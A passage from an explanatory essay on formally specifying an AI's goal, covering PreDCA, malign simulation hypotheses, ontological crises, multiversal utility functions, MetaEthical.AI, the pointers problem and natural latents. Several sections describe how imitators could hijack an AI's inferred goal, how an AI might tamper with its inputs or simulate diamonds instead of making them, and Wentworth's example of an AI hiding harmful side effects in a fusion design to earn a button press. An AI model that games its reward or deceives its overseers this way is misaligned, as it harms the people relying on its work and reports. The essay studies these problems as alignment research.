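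Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match what the AI observes, including the feedback loop in which the AI and the user respond to each other. The simulator can add a faster loop, but it can't slow down the user's loop. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe everything, so the simulator could delay signals in places the AI knows little about, such as parts of the user's brain. Kosoy replied that a slightly slower user would still be within the threshold.

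For example, suppose the threshold is one second and the user usually responds in 0.4 seconds. A simulator that responds in a millisecond would count as a second user, so the AI would discard the hypothesis. To be the only user, the simulator would have to delay the real user by more than 0.6 seconds in every exchange, and the AI would notice the delay. Kosoy's argument is the stronger one.

She then raised a more worrying case, in which the simulation contains only a model of the user that can produce the right words on the screen but is too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user. She thought the theory might need a definition of a coarse-grained agent, or that any model good enough to fool the AI might turn out to be an agent with similar goals. Soto accepted that this was the difficult part.

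The threshold can also make the AI discard our own world for having too many users. A colleague at the next desk, a cat on the keyboard or a sufficiently capable virus scanner might be inside the threshold along with the engineer. The designers could launch the AI in a room with only one person in it, but to exclude the virus scanner they would still need to set a minimum level of agency for users.

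An imitator doesn't have to become the user. The makers of *Stage* could stay far outside the loop and simulate an engineer who behaves normally in everything the AI can observe but wants the valley to flood. There is still exactly one user under the threshold, so the hypothesis is kept. A commenter on PreDCA made a similar point about hypotheses that model the right human subtly wrongly. Kosoy hoped for a theorem that would rule out every such hypothesis, though its exact assumptions still had to be worked out. When Soto doubted that any procedure could cope with so many possible attacks, Kosoy compared the task with cryptography, where a proof can cover every attack without listing them. The comparison is fair, though cryptographers start from a precise definition of what an attacker can do, which PreDCA doesn't have yet.

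Soto's other technical objection was to the bridge transform. One program might search for a contradiction in a mathematical theory while another searches for a proof that the theory is consistent. If one succeeds, the other can't. A computer that runs only the first program therefore carries information about the second, and the bridge transform may indicate that both are running. The transform seems to detect which programs a universe contains information about, rather than which programs it runs.

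Kosoy accepts this for programs that are known to be equivalent, and would count a program that does exactly what an uploaded human does as that human. Soto then changed the second program so that it simulates a person in a room who gets an electric shock if a contradiction turns up, and outputs only whether the person screamed. Soto asked whether a computer that merely searches for contradictions would then contain a person in pain. Kosoy said no, because a person in a room involves many further outputs, such as everything the person thinks and does before screaming, and the plain search carries no information about those. Soto agreed, and this seems to answer the objection for the purpose of finding people.

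Soto and Kosoy didn't settle the question of values. Soto feared that the AI would lock in people's present habits and biases along with what they really care about. Kosoy didn't think this was a meaningful concern, because someone who wants later generations to make their own decisions has a utility function that includes this wish. That is true if the AI infers the utility function correctly, but the case of the engineer's Fridays suggests that it might not.

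### An agreement theorem, and later versions

Kosoy hopes for a proof based on an extension of a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. He showed that two people who start with the same prior can't disagree once each knows what the other believes, even if their evidence differs. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary AI and its user, because each has a prior about its own inputs, so their priors differ. An AI could then conclude that it is in a simulation while a person looking at the same evidence does not. In a physicalist theory, both have hypotheses about the same world seen from outside.

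She conjectures that an AI and a user in close contact would therefore form similar beliefs. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely must also contain a detailed simulation of the user, so the user has as much reason as the AI to take seriously the possibility of being in it. Every hypothesis the AI ends up with would then contain the user, in the right relation to the AI, and PreDCA might not need to filter out malign hypotheses.

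Kosoy points out two gaps in the conjecture. The first is again the crude model of the user. The second is that the theorem may require the two agents to have similar utility functions. The argument would then be circular, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user through the theorem. She thought the circularity might resolve favourably, as it does for certain programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other, but she had no proof.

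A later version of the protocol is called physicalist superimitation, a name that suggests an AI that does what its user would do with far greater abilities. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), Kosoy named it as one candidate for an alignment protocol that researchers could formally prove effective. The proposal raised no money. The new papers Kosoy announced in 2025 were about the mathematics of learning under Knightian uncertainty, which researchers would need before they could prove that the protocol works.

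Kosoy has since written about computational superimitation (COSI), apparently a successor to this proposal. A critic hoped that she and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence, since very few people understand the assumptions well enough to question them. Speaking for her group, CORAL, Kosoy answered that she does hope to build one based on COSI or some development of it, but only once the theory is much further along. CORAL would first have to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models. She would support a global moratorium that included CORAL. Without one, if other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence, she won't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

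## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

PreDCA identifies its user separately in each hypothesis and infers the goal from what that person does. Designers could instead define the goal by hand in one world model that they understand. They would then need a rule for carrying the goal over when the AI replaces that model with a better one.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep part of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to state. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model, and the agent can't plan until the function is translated into the new model's terms.

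A goal about the agent's own inputs would avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. Like Leake, De Blanc rejects such a goal because the agent could tamper with its inputs.

### Diamonds as a test case

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) isolates this difficulty by asking how, given vast computing power, one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The simplified problem also puts the agent's processor outside the world it acts on and assumes there are no similar agents. This leaves ontology identification, the problem of attaching the goal to a model of the world that will change in ways nobody foresaw.

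Suppose the programmers write the definition while the AI's model treats atoms as basic objects, each labelled with its element. The AI then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no labels. A chemist would repair the definition at once, since carbon is whatever has six protons in its nucleus, but the AI has only the old definition and the new model. It also faces questions that did not arise in the old model. A carbon-14 atom, for example, has six protons and forms the usual bonds, but it eventually decays into nitrogen, and no atom in the old model could change element.

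QACI's formula doesn't need to define diamond. A reply under *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* points out that QACI would solve the problem if the people answering the questions wanted diamonds. They could find carbon in the new physics themselves. In the constructions below, the formula has to identify the carbon.

### Matching two models by how they behave

De Blanc's world models have a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, and each state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The actions and sensor readings belong to the agent's body, so they are the same in the old model and the new one.

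His method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be probabilistic, so a new state may count as half one old state and half another. Once the agent has the map, the translation is an average:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*), summed over all old states *o*

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if their structures are identical and closely if they are nearly identical. He expects a close match because both models describe the same reality.

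He also uses a map ψ in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. The agent starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. In simplified notation, the best pair of maps has the smallest value of:

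Σ [D(T_new, ψT_oldφ) + D(T_old, φT_newψ)] + D(A_new, A_oldφ) + D(A_old, A_newψ)

The sum runs over the actions. Each T is a table of transition probabilities for one action, and each A is a table of sensor probabilities. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over all starting states. It measures how many extra bits someone would need on average to record events from one distribution using a code designed for another. (The sensor terms in de Blanc's printed formula multiply tables whose sizes don't fit, so this version follows his description in words.)

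He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs was:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
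|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would get 1 and the new third about 0.5. That also seems a reasonable way to divide a goal that doesn't fit the new model.

### Two perfect maps with opposite results

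The ends of the corridor look different. Suppose instead that an AI at the dam has an old model with two states, gate open and gate shut, and a utility of 1 for shut. It can wait, which changes nothing, or pull a lever, which moves the gate to the other position. Its only sensor is a lamp that is always lit. The AI then learns a model in terms of particles, which also has two states, X and Y. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, and pulling the lever switches it to the other.

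| Map | Disagreement in bits |
|---|---|
| X is open, Y is shut | 0 |
| X is shut, Y is open | 0 |
| Each is half open and half shut | 8 |

Both exact maps are perfect, but one makes the AI shut the gate and the other makes it open the gate. The mixed map has one bit of disagreement in each direction for each of two starting states under each of two actions. Averaging the exact maps gives X and Y a utility of 0.5 each, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. De Blanc's own requirement rules out using the names "open" and "shut" to choose between the maps.

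A better sensor distinguishes the two maps. Suppose X is in fact the open gate, and a gauge in the valley shows the right reading, wet or dry, 80% of the time. The correct map still has no disagreement, while the wrong one has 4.8 bits. But a search that moves in small steps may get stuck at the wrong map, because any small change to it adds more disagreement about the lever and about waiting than it removes from the gauge readings. De Blanc's program reached several such dead ends in the corridor. Trying many starting points works for a tiny model, but he concedes that this is impractical for large ones.

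Diamonds raise two further difficulties. First, the formula weights all states equally, whatever the goal. Most differences between states of a nuclear model have nothing to do with diamond, so a map that handles carbon badly could score better than one that handles it well by fitting everything else slightly better. Second, a nuclear model may use far shorter time steps than a chemical one. De Blanc lists time steps of different sizes as an unsolved problem, along with continuous models and changes to the agent's sensors.

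In De Blanc's scheme, the programmers supply the old model and its utilities, the AI supplies the new model, and the formula links the two. Only the sensors and actions connect either model to the world. He also suggests that programmers describe a family of possible models and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then always have a goal, provided the family contained a good enough model. This would be difficult for the programmers if the AI might discover new physics.

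### One structure in every universe

Kosoy tried to avoid repeated translation by defining a goal for all possible universes at once. Her post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, written under the name Squark some years before PreDCA, treats a universe as an endless sequence of bits and weights the sequences by the universal prior. The utility function depends on the instances of one chosen structure that the sequences contain.

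Kosoy's example is an agent that wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. If it lived in the Game of Life, it could count the gliders in the region it can affect, giving later ones less weight. To make the goal work in other universes, she fixes an encoding that turns any sequence of bits into a history of grid cells, whether or not that history obeys the rules. The score counts gliders among the cells that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for each cell that breaks them.

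Suppose the grid has 1,000 cells at some moment, 990 of them obey the rules, and these contain three gliders. With a penalty of 0.01 per bad cell, that moment adds 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 before the discount for time. In a grid of random bits, about half the cells break the rules, so the penalty is about 5, with few gliders to offset it.

This method also finds a Game of Life running on a laptop in our universe. The universal prior includes a program that computes our universe, reads the cells from the laptop's memory and prints them in the right encoding, even though a direct record of our physics would not look like a grid. The program's weight falls with the combined length of its two parts, the universe program and the reading program. Reading programs work like extractors, except that the designers don't choose data for them to match. Every program that prints a history with gliders counts, and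 the agent picks the action that leads to the highest weighted total.

Kosoy suggests that human values concern an "innate" model of the world, present at birth or acquired in early childhood, that consists mostly of people, their emotions and their relationships. Replacing the rules of the Game of Life with this model would give a utility function that covers biological humans, uploaded humans and anything else with a short decoding into the model.

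The utility function has to be bounded. Otherwise, the utilities of some computable universes grow far faster than their weights shrink, and the expected value almost always diverges. Discounting for time also has much less effect than it seems to. If weights halve at every step, an event a billion steps into a universe counts for almost nothing, but another program can start printing at that event with only about 30 more bits. The agent will give weight to the distant future whether or not the designers intended it.

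### Short readings that find the wrong thing

In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, one reader objected that the choice of encoding could determine what the agent pursues. If somebody designed an encoding in which gliders appear only when the universe has some silly property, the agent would pursue that property. Kosoy answered that switching encodings changes the weights by at most a factor of 2^K, where K is the description length of the conversion, much as switching universal machines does. The reader pointed out that evidence eventually corrects a bad prior but not a bad goal. The reader is right, but designers can limit the damage by choosing a plain encoding, such as one bit for each cell.

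A plain encoding leaves another weakness. A program could compute our universe, check whether the dam's gate is open, and print a grid full of gliders if it is and an empty grid if it isn't. This program may be no longer than the one that reads the laptop, because it reads one bit instead of a whole grid and a simple pattern of gliders takes few bits to describe. It would give an agent that wants gliders a reason to open the gate.

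A mirror-image program prints gliders if the gate is shut, and the two would cancel if they had the same length. But suppose the first program adds 2,000 bits to the universe program, its mirror image adds 2,001, and the laptop reader adds 2,100. The difference in weight between the first two is then 2⁹⁹ times the weight of the laptop reader, so the agent would open the gate for the sake of gliders that don't exist.

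Chalmers's condition for implementing a computation would exclude both programs. In a real Game of Life, changing one cell changes what happens to its neighbours, whereas these programs generate the whole grid themselves. Kosoy's formula can't apply the condition because it scores only the finished sequence.

The reader who objected to the encoding suggested a remedy that might help, which is to give programs that try to predict the world a simulator of the Game of Life and favor calling it over writing a new one. The goal then depends on how the successful predictors use the simulator. A good predictor would not call it to predict a gate, because gliders don't help with that prediction. The reader conceded that the incentives for using the simulator had serious flaws, partly because a predictor might write a slightly different one that also allows for errors caused by cosmic rays.

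Favouring short translations can also exclude the right one. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* notes that an honest translator may have to interpret a very large and sophisticated predictor, so a strong demand for simplicity may rule out the honest translator. The same problem applies to the universal prior, which gives less weight to longer reading programs.

To make diamonds this way, the designers would replace the Game of Life with rules for how atoms bond, and the agent would count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Real carbon breaks those rules whenever radiation knocks an atom loose or a nucleus decays. A computer simulation can obey them perfectly, and the agent can arrange the computer's memory so that a short program can read it. So the agent may do better by simulating diamonds than by making them. This problem doesn't arise for gliders,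 because a glider on a laptop is a real glider. Whether it arises for people depends on whether one counts an uploaded person as a real person.

The designers supply the structure and the encoding, and the universal prior includes every way of reading a universe, so nobody has to recognise our world or even the right instance in it. For gliders, the structure is a few lines of code, but nobody has written down the innate human model. Kosoy's follow-up, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015), discusses how discovering a theory of physics lets such an agent approximate its decisions. This makes the decisions easier but doesn't provide the missing human model.

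### A goal computed from brains

In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku tries to get the human part from brains. She published it in 2019 as a program for an infinitely powerful computer. She wrote it in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, so that the code would be as exact as a mathematical definition.

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world, including the brains of its adults. The main function takes the world model and the set of brain models as separate inputs. Someone must therefore identify our world and mark the brains in it before the calculation starts.

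These inputs are causal Markov models. They give the probability of each possible next state given the current one, and also what would follow if someone intervened to set one of the variables. Ku takes the notion of a causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of neurons. A function translates brain states into states of the algorithm. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires that letting the brain run and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the algorithms that meet this requirement, Ku prefers those that compress the brain's behaviour well, have coherent beliefs, choose effective means to their ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible.

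Suppose the engineer shuts the gate whenever an alarm rings. The engineer may want the valley dry and believe that shutting the gate keeps it dry, or may want a flood and believe that shutting the gate causes one. These two explanations mirror each other, as X and Y do. Both predict the same action, and under both the engineer acts sensibly given their beliefs.

Ku's other criteria can break this tie. After every storm, the engineer sees dry houses. Someone with coherent beliefs who expected a flood would be surprised and change their mind. The algorithm has to account for the engineer's brain after the storm as well as the hand on the switch, so the first explanation fits much better. This is an advantage over inferring goals from actions alone, though it depends on brain data that nobody can yet collect.

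The algorithm's beliefs must also refer to something in the world model. In Ku's theory, the simplest mental contents are sense data that refer to their own occurrence, and the brain builds all other contents from these using logical and causal relations. "Water" then refers to whatever plays the causal role that the brain assigns to water.

For example, a jeweller who wants diamonds may think of a diamond as a clear, very hard stone that gives a certain reading on a tester. Moissanite, which is silicon carbide, fools some testers, so it could have the same causal role in the jeweller's mind. But most jewellers would say they never meant moissanite. If the jeweller's brain also contains the thought that chemists know the difference, the program might be able to use that thought to identify diamond as carbon, but only if the thought is definite enough to pick out one thing in a model of particles.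 Work on natural latents, which are variables that different models of the same world should share, addresses that condition.

### Which version of the engineer counts

People's present values may contain mistakes, so Ku doesn't use them directly. The program simulates all the ways a person might continue and combines the preferences they would end up with. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and remain recognisably the same person.

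One commenter asked how the program could tell a distortion from part of someone's personality, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. Changes caused by noise, bias or mere association would usually count as distortions. She doesn't list the standards in advance because the program has to find them in each brain.

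The weights still need numbers. Here are three possible continuations of an engineer who currently wants the gate open, with invented values and the assumption that the factors multiply:

| Continuation | Meets own standards | Same person | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies past floods, now wants it shut | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| Never thinks about it, still wants it open | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.280 |
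| Has a brain injury, no longer cares | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

The engineer who never thinks about it has 62% of the weight and the one who studied the floods has 36%, so the idealised engineer would probably open the gate. If the designers squared the first factor, the shares would be 42% and 55%, and the gate would stay shut. The person's own standards determine the entries in the first column, but the designers decide how much that column affects the result.

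Ku then uses a social welfare function to combine different people's results, which she describes as finding a centre of gravity between their preferences. To compare people whose concepts differ, the program first replaces the concepts with the things they refer to in the world model. Her first version used only the order in which people rank outcomes. When a commenter asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, she agreed that the rankings should cover gambles too.

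The same commenter noticed that the compromise depends on how finely the world model divides outcomes. Take three residents who rank the gate's positions as follows:

- shut, half open, open
- half open, open, shut
- open, shut, half open

Suppose the compromise is the ranking that reverses the fewest of the residents' preferences between pairs of outcomes. Each resident's ranking reverses four preferences, so the three rankings tie. Now suppose better physics splits "shut" into two states that differ only in the position of a few atoms, and no resident cares which occurs. Every pair that involves "shut" then counts twice. The ranking that starts with "open" now reverses six preferences and the other two reverse seven each, so the gate opens. If the new physics had split "half open" instead, the gate would stay shut.

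Merging outcomes that everybody ranks equally would restore the tie, but one resident with a faint preference about the atoms would prevent the merger. An ontological crisis can therefore change what the group wants even when the program has translated each person's goal perfectly. Preferences over gambles could avoid this if they measured how much each person cares, but that would require a way to compare how strongly different people feel.

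### Where Ku's world model comes from

A commenter expected the project to include steps that nobody knows how to compute, such as mapping a brain to its rational self's values. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part she knew of was description length, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She said the rest would run on a large enough computer, though it would take an absurd number of steps. She had automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, and expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. Even if the program runs correctly, it could still assign someone the wrong values.

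A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a talk Ku gave in 2021, doubted that an AI should first work out human values and only later fit them into its model of the world, and suggested doing both at once. Ku replied that a practical version could use approximations and ordinary data about people, but that the AI needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating. Her reply is a convincing reason to write the definition, but it doesn't help if the values change with the model the AI uses to describe them.

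Ku states that her first version takes the world's ontology as given, perhaps from an oracle or from whatever model the AI has inferred. Relying on an oracle that knows the true model assumes away the problem of finding our world. If the AI infers the model instead, every earlier difficulty returns. A malign hypothesis also contains brains, so if the AI adopted one, Ku's program would idealise and combine the values of people the imitators had designed.

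## Pointing at the variables in a person's world model

Ku's program has to work out what a person's concept of water refers to in a world model that the person has never seen. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that almost any attempt to give an AI human values faces the same problem. People care about trees, cars and their friends' happiness. These are latent variables, quantities in a world model that nobody observes directly but that explain what people do observe. For example, a person infers a tree from patches of green and brown, and a friend's happiness from a voice on the telephone.

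The pointers problem is to determine which variables in another model, or in the world itself, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth sets it out for an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. That utility depends on the latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them. For example, someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft wants the name to be there, even though they can never check.

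An AI can't just adopt the person's model, because that model may predict badly. But if the AI uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables in the person's utility function. In the extreme case, a person cares about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist, so a pointer has nothing to refer to.

### Why asking and watching fall short

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People give a low rank to any world whose pictures include a mass grave, probably from a news report. But most pictures of a world with a massacre don't show it, so people rank many such worlds normally, and the AI concludes that they prefer massacres to stay out of the news. If the AI asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences using a world model that may not be able to represent the action. Premodern people,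 for example, could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

People's behaviour reveals only how they value things they can affect. Suppose someone's utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness. If a decision affects only one of those people, the decision-maker needs to consider only that person's term. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about the stranger, but nothing they do will show it.

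This is a problem for PreDCA, which infers its user's goal from behaviour. The record of the engineer's 20 nights at the gate fits "keep this valley dry" and "keep this valley and all the others dry" equally well. If the broader goal takes ten more bits to describe, it gets 1/1,024 as much weight. The engineer could never affect the other valleys, but a powerful AI could, and it would probably have learned a goal that ignores them.

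One reviewer of *The Pointers Problem*, using Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, suggests how a goal could apply to every model from the start. The person's values refer to a fixed, deliberately vague model, with states such as "valley wet" and "valley dry" but few rules about what follows what. Each detailed hypothesis must include a map ι (iota) from its own states to the vague ones that respects the vague model's rules. If *r* is the reward in the vague model, a detailed state *s* has the reward *r*(ι(*s*)).

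New physics that fits the vague model then can't leave the goal undefined. The reviewer doesn't say what the agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations. In the last section's example, where an AI has a particle model of the dam, either state X or state Y could be the open gate. The prior would then include that model twice, with opposite rewards.

A commenter adds that the AI should use the person's prior as well as their utility function. If the AI believes that the Moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the AI will make plans the person has no reason to trust, even if it has a perfect copy of their utility function. The commenter means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, since their present beliefs are full of mistakes. That seems right, but it means a formal goal has to specify how to find this prior in a person's head, as well as the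 utility function.

### Understanding people and caring about them

In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo asked why this would remain a problem for a very capable AI, which will probably understand English well enough to identify the right variables from a sentence. Wentworth answered that understanding isn't enough. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person offers to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the button press.

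Ngo thought this confused identifying a concept with making an AI care about it, which he called the motivation problem. A person could talk to an alien until both agreed on what human happiness is, and the alien might still be indifferent to it. Ngo saw this as very different from the problem of a child who believes in ghosts, whose concept refers to nothing.

Wentworth replied that a matching variable inside the AI only makes a pointer possible. Somebody still has to know which variable it is, or describe it so precisely that nothing else fits. People might steer an AI with commands, with examples or by changing its neurons, but they always have to make sure they have picked out only what they want.

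Ngo's distinction is sound, and researchers working on formal goals rely on it when they assume an AI that will pursue any formula. But the distinction doesn't make an English sentence usable in a formal goal. A formula can use the AI's understanding of English only if it defines that understanding mathematically and specifies where to find it.

### When two models must share a variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when a translation between two models must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. They agree on the probability of every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can calculate hers.

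A latent variable Λ (lambda) mediates between the observations if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Any information that the observations share then goes through Λ.

A latent variable is redundant if each observation determines it without help from the other:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph if any one patch reveals it.

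A natural latent mediates between the parts of a system and is redundant across them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container is an example. It is redundant because we can learn it from any sizeable portion of the gas. It mediates because, once we know it, the details of one portion tell us almost nothing about those of a distant one.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

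Naturalness is enough because Bob's variable accounts for everything the observations share. Each observation determines Alice's variable, so the observations share its value, and Bob's variable must determine it too. A weaker condition would not be enough, because the definition allows Bob to use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

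We can also construct the translation by taking a value of Bob's variable, finding an observation it allows, and applying Alice's rule for determining her own variable from that observation. Every observation that Bob's value allows gives the same result.

This could also determine which of X and Y is the open gate. If two perfectly reliable gauges in the valley showed the gate's position, "open" would be redundant between them, and only one of the two maps would match the gauges.

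### Two batches of coin flips

Real gauges are sometimes wrong, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose Bob's variable falls short of mediation by *m* bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by *r* bits. Someone who knows the value of Bob's variable then has at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

A gauge that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about a gate that is equally likely to be open or shut. The limit is 1.44 bits, which is useless because the gate's position contains only one bit of information. With 25 independent readings from each gauge, each set of readings leaves about 0.002 bits, so the limit is close to zero.

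Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The first batch determines its own majority, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. If Alice thinks in majorities and Bob thinks in biases, her "mostly heads" translates into his "bias towards heads".

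The bias itself fits the definition less well, although Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an intuitive example of a natural latent. No finite number of flips determines every digit of the bias. We can round it by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and asking only which range it falls in. These are rough calculations for Carol's coin:

| Number of ranges | Uncertainty about the range after one batch (bits) | Information the batches still share once we know the range (bits) |
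|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.0 |

A natural latent would have values near zero in both columns. Wider ranges reduce the uncertainty but leave more shared information unexplained, and extra flips don't remove this trade-off.

This matters less for pointing than it might seem, because Bob's variable determines Alice's if his mediates and hers is redundant, even if hers doesn't explain everything the observations share. A coarse fact such as "mostly heads" therefore translates well even though it leaves out most of what the batches have in common.

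### Happiness, ghosts and fair coins

The 0.058 bits are an average, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. For an exactly fair coin, knowing the bias doesn't help predict the majority, so the uncertainty is a full bit. This does little harm if coins turn up at random, but an AI with a goal chooses which situations to bring about. If it gains from making fair coins, it will make them, and those are the coins for which the translation fails. The guarantee holds for the probabilities the agents started with, and an AI that rearranges the world may make those probabilities very inaccurate.

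The agents must also agree about X₁ and X₂, but a powerful AI will usually predict better than a person does. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observations, so this difference may not matter for everyday concepts such as trees.

A friend's happiness is harder to point to. Suppose the engineer knows a friend in the valley through letters and visits. If the friend might be hiding his misery from everyone, the letters and visits both reveal his cheerful manner, but neither determines whether he is happy. The theorem then guarantees a pointer to his manner but not to his happiness, and an AI could satisfy a goal based on that pointer by making him better at seeming cheerful. A brain scan would help only if the engineer's own model included what a happy brain looks like.

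A person's belief in something that doesn't exist, such as a ghost, can cause trouble even when the theorem applies. For example, a homeowner might believe that a ghost is restless whenever the attic and the cellar both creak, while the AI's model contains wind and no ghosts. If the homeowner predicts the creaks correctly, and a creak in either room always comes with one in the other, "the ghost is restless" translates into "the wind is strong". An AI with the goal of calming the ghost would then put up a windbreak. The homeowner might be satisfied with that, or might feel that the AI hadn't done what they wanted.

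Wentworth expects a general method to find most correspondences and to report an error when there isn't one, as with ghosts. In this house, the method would report success. The commenter who recommended using the person's prior thinks the AI should learn how people would want it to handle such cases, since they have often discovered that something they valued doesn't exist. This is better than any fixed rule, but the AI would first have to find the person's judgement about such cases.

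Designers could put the definition of a natural latent into a formal goal. For example, they might supply two large sets of photographs of trees, use QACI's location function Loc to find both in each hypothesis, and define "tree" by what the sets have in common. But a natural latent contains all the redundant information, which might include the make of camera and the season as well as the trees. The designers would still have to separate the trees from the rest, and they would depend on Loc to find the photographs in the right world.

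### Pointing at a file instead

Leake's approach points at a file instead of using concepts such as trees, which should make it depend less on the details of physics. When asked about gliders, a member of Orthogonal also doubted that pointing to gliders, strawberries or diamonds (the target in Yudkowsky's diamond-maximiser problem) would solve anything.

The theorem partly supports the choice of a file, which is a clearer case than a tree or a diamond. If the designers copy a random file onto two disks, each disk determines the contents, and nothing else about the disks need be related. The contents are then an exact natural latent. Any model that fully explains why the disks agree must determine all eight billion bits, whatever physics the model uses.

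But the designers want the file only because of the person who will read it. In Leake's retelling of QACI, they choose a competent, honourable person and give them a rock engraved with a one-gigabyte key. Leake thinks this reduces the problem of defining the goal to the much smaller, psychological problem of finding someone smart and reasonable whose values are likely to stay intact.

The formula has no term for the engineer, so a signed reply from an assistant or a computer program counts the same as the engineer's. The designers must ensure that the right person answers by choosing who has access to the office and whether the door is locked. This is an advantage, because a lock is easier to check than a definition of a person. However, they can check the lock only in the real week, while the goal depends on weeks that never happened.

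Leake later planned a version without the file, called QACI 2, which she now considers superseded by another design, ESP. The QACI 2 formula would have located the user as whatever was interacting with the AI's computer. This would have been close to PreDCA's user detection, and would have needed a way to tell the user from a cat on the keyboard. Files are easier to find than people, but using a file doesn't remove the need to identify a person.

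### Using the concepts an AI already has

*The Plan* (2025) describes a different approach, in which researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then search those concepts for a good target and redirect the AI towards it, without having to define a person mathematically.

The best argument for this approach is that an AI may already have learned the relevant concepts during training. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have identified nearly all the possible meanings beforehand. They also say that today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret. If an AI has a million concepts and one of them is the right one, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no examples, or 20 bits, are enough to pick it out. By comparison, describing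 our universe and how to read a disk takes about two million bits, by the guesses used earlier.

A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* made the same case with GPT-4. When someone asks such a system to pass the butter, it correctly interprets the request as meaning the butter on the table, although nobody has given it a formula for butter or could supply one.

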